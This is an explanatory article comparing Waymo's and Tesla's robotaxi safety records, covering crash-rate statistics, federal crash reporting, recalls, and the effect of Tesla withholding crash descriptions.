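As evidence on deaths, Waymo cites a simulation in which its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results suggest that Waymo's software avoids many fatal human mistakes. The simulation can't measure how often the software would make a fatal mistake that no human driver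 would make, because every case started with a human crash.

### Tesla's robotaxis in Texas

Tesla's record is much shorter and harder to interpret. Its Austin service opened in June 2025 with about a dozen cars carrying safety monitors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). By mid-January 2026, Tesla had reported 14 crashes over an estimated 800,000 miles, or about one every 57,000 miles. Fortune (2026) calculated that this was four or eight times the human rate, depending on which source it used for human crashes.

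With 14 crashes, the Poisson model gives a 95% interval for the crash rate of one every 34,000 to one every 105,000 miles. The mileage is also uncertain because it is extrapolated from paid miles and may leave out trips without passengers. The choice of comparison changes the answer much more than either uncertainty does.

| What the comparison counts | Miles per crash | Expected in 800,000 miles | Tesla's 14 as a multiple (95% interval) |
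|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes that human drivers report to the police | 500,000 | 1.6 | 8.8 (4.8 to 14.7) |
| Minor collisions of drivers in Teslas, by Tesla's count | 229,000 | 3.5 | 4.0 (2.2 to 6.7) |
| Human crashes, adjusted for unreported ones | 200,000 | 4.0 | 3.5 (1.9 to 5.9) |
| Crashes that Waymo reported to the government | 98,600 | 8.1 | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.9) |

The adjusted human figure comes from *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* (Jacobs, 2026), and the Waymo figure comes from Electrek. If we compared Waymo's reported crashes with police-reported human crashes, Waymo would look about five times worse than human drivers, even though it has 82% fewer injury crashes. This is because robotaxi companies must report scrapes that most drivers would never report. In 41% of Waymo's reported crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists,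 the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

Tesla's crash rate in this period may have been about the same as Waymo's or somewhat worse. But Tesla had monitors who could stop the car, and Electrek points out that nobody outside the company knows how many crashes the monitors prevented. The reporting rule also became narrower in June 2025, just before Tesla's first crashes, so Waymo's total includes more trivial contacts.

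In May 2026, Tesla released its descriptions of 17 crashes from July 2025 to March 2026, all with a safety monitor present. The average speed was 5.9 mph, according to EVWire. In most of the crashes, another road user hit the robotaxi, often while it was stationary. The rest included the two crashes under remote driving, at least two in which a robotaxi's mirror clipped another vehicle, and one in which a robotaxi hit a dog that had run into the street.

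These descriptions make the high crash rate look less alarming. They also contain little evidence about split-second failures, because when a monitor stops the car in time, there is no crash to report.

Tesla began running some cars without monitors on January 22, 2026. By the end of September, these cars had driven nearly 2 million miles and been in 24 reported crashes, according to Motorhead. That is about one crash every 83,000 miles, with an uncertainty interval of 56,000 to 130,000 miles. Motorhead stresses the increase from three crashes in July to nine in August and six in September, but the driverless fleet was also growing quickly, so the monthly counts alone don't show that the cars became more dangerous.

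The crash rate without monitors is not clearly different from the rate with them. This could mean that the monitors had prevented few crashes, or that they had prevented many and Tesla improved the software before removing them. Tesla could also have chosen easier streets. Speeds before the crashes were low. The median was 1 mph across all 43 robotaxi reports, with and without monitors, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026).

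Tesla emphasises serious outcomes, reporting no injuries, airbag deployments, or collisions with pedestrians or cyclists in 3.1 million miles without a monitor up to October 18. It estimates that human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury crashes, 4.1 airbag crashes and 0.52 collisions with pedestrians or cyclists over the same distance, according to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026).

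If those estimates are right, human drivers would have had about a 1 in 9,000 chance of causing no injury crash and a 1.7% chance of causing no airbag crash. Both results are good evidence that the cars do better than people on the streets where the cars operate. The result for pedestrians and cyclists provides almost no evidence, because human drivers would have had a 59% chance of matching it.

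Tesla's injury figure includes only collisions in which the robotaxi made the first contact, so it leaves out a crash in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign and someone went to hospital. Excluding that crash is reasonable if the human estimate also excludes such crashes, but Waymo's count would include it. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, we would expect about two in 3.1 million miles, so one injury crash is compatible with Tesla's cars being safer than Waymo's, equally safe, or somewhat less safe.

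### How failures come to light after release

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems and above. California has required crash reports from companies testing automated cars since 2014, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains. A federal report has fixed fields, such as the car's speed and the worst injury, and a written description of the crash.

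These reports are filed only after a crash, so they will not include a driverless car that swerves into an empty lane and back. Passengers and bystanders sometimes document such errors. Within weeks of the Austin launch, NHTSA contacted Tesla about videos of robotaxis driving on the wrong side of the road and braking suddenly. In October 2026, NHTSA was examining reports that Tesla's robotaxis had exceeded speed limits near schools, although none of those incidents had caused a collision or an injury, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026).

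When several reports suggest a common cause, NHTSA can open a defect investigation, as it did over FSD's late warnings in poor visibility. If the investigation finds a safety defect, the manufacturer has to recall the cars. A recall for driving software is usually a software update, which may not require a workshop visit.

In 2025, Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars because their software could drive into chains, gates and similar barriers. Pre-release testing had not removed the fault. NHTSA had opened an investigation a year earlier, after a series of such collisions, and Waymo had updated its fleet before it filed the recall. A single collision might have looked like a freak event, but the series made it clear that the cars shared a weakness. A test driver would probably have braked for most of these barriers without much thought, so the fault might have been harder to recognise with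 a person aboard.

A pattern appears sooner in a larger fleet. If a fault causes a collision every 10 million miles, Waymo's cars would have about five such collisions a quarter, while Tesla's cars without monitors would have had a 27% chance of at least one in their first 3.1 million miles. But a larger fleet also exposes more people to a rare fault before it is repaired.

### What withheld descriptions conceal

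Until May 2026, Tesla marked its robotaxi crash descriptions as confidential business information. Outsiders could see that a robotaxi had hit an animal at 27 mph, but not that a dog had run in front of it. They also could not tell that remote operators had been driving in two of the crashes, so anyone who judged the software by those crashes was attributing human mistakes to it.

The fixed fields can't replace the descriptions. In two of the five crashes under remote driving, Tesla mentioned the remote operator only in the description, not in the field meant for that information. Outsiders can also use the descriptions to check a company's public statements. In July 2026, Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, said that any incidents without a monitor involved other road users hitting stationary robotaxis, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles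 with ‘zero notable incidents’*. That is hard to reconcile with the Houston crash, for which Tesla had listed a remote operator as the driver.

Tesla still withholds descriptions of many crashes with a person behind the wheel. Eight Cybercab crashes had appeared in federal data by November 2026. Four involved cars in the robotaxi service, all at 5 mph or less, and their descriptions are public. The other four involved test cars with steering wheels and human drivers, and Tesla redacted every description. These included both crashes with injuries and the fastest crash, a collision with a car at 53 mph on a Philadelphia highway.

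A fast crash with a test driver aboard is the kind of event in which a split-second failure might show up. The Cybercab may have swerved, braked for no reason or failed to detect the other car, or the other driver may have caused the crash. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight US crashes in two months* (2026) notes that the public data don't show who was at fault.

The same problem arises with deaths in customers' cars. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three further fatal crashes in redacted federal records. The records list a driver-assistance system as engaged, but that doesn't show whether it caused the crashes.

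A crash description of a few sentences seems unlikely to help a competitor much, though companies argue that it can reveal commercial secrets. Waymo publishes its own descriptions. Tesla also benefited from releasing its descriptions in May, since most of the crashes turned out to be minor and many were other people's fault.

Even a full description of a crash is only the company's summary. To identify a split-second failure, an investigator needs to know when the software first detected the hazard, what it predicted, what path it planned and when it began to brake. The NTSB published that sequence for the Tempe crash, but companies don't have to include it in federal crash reports.
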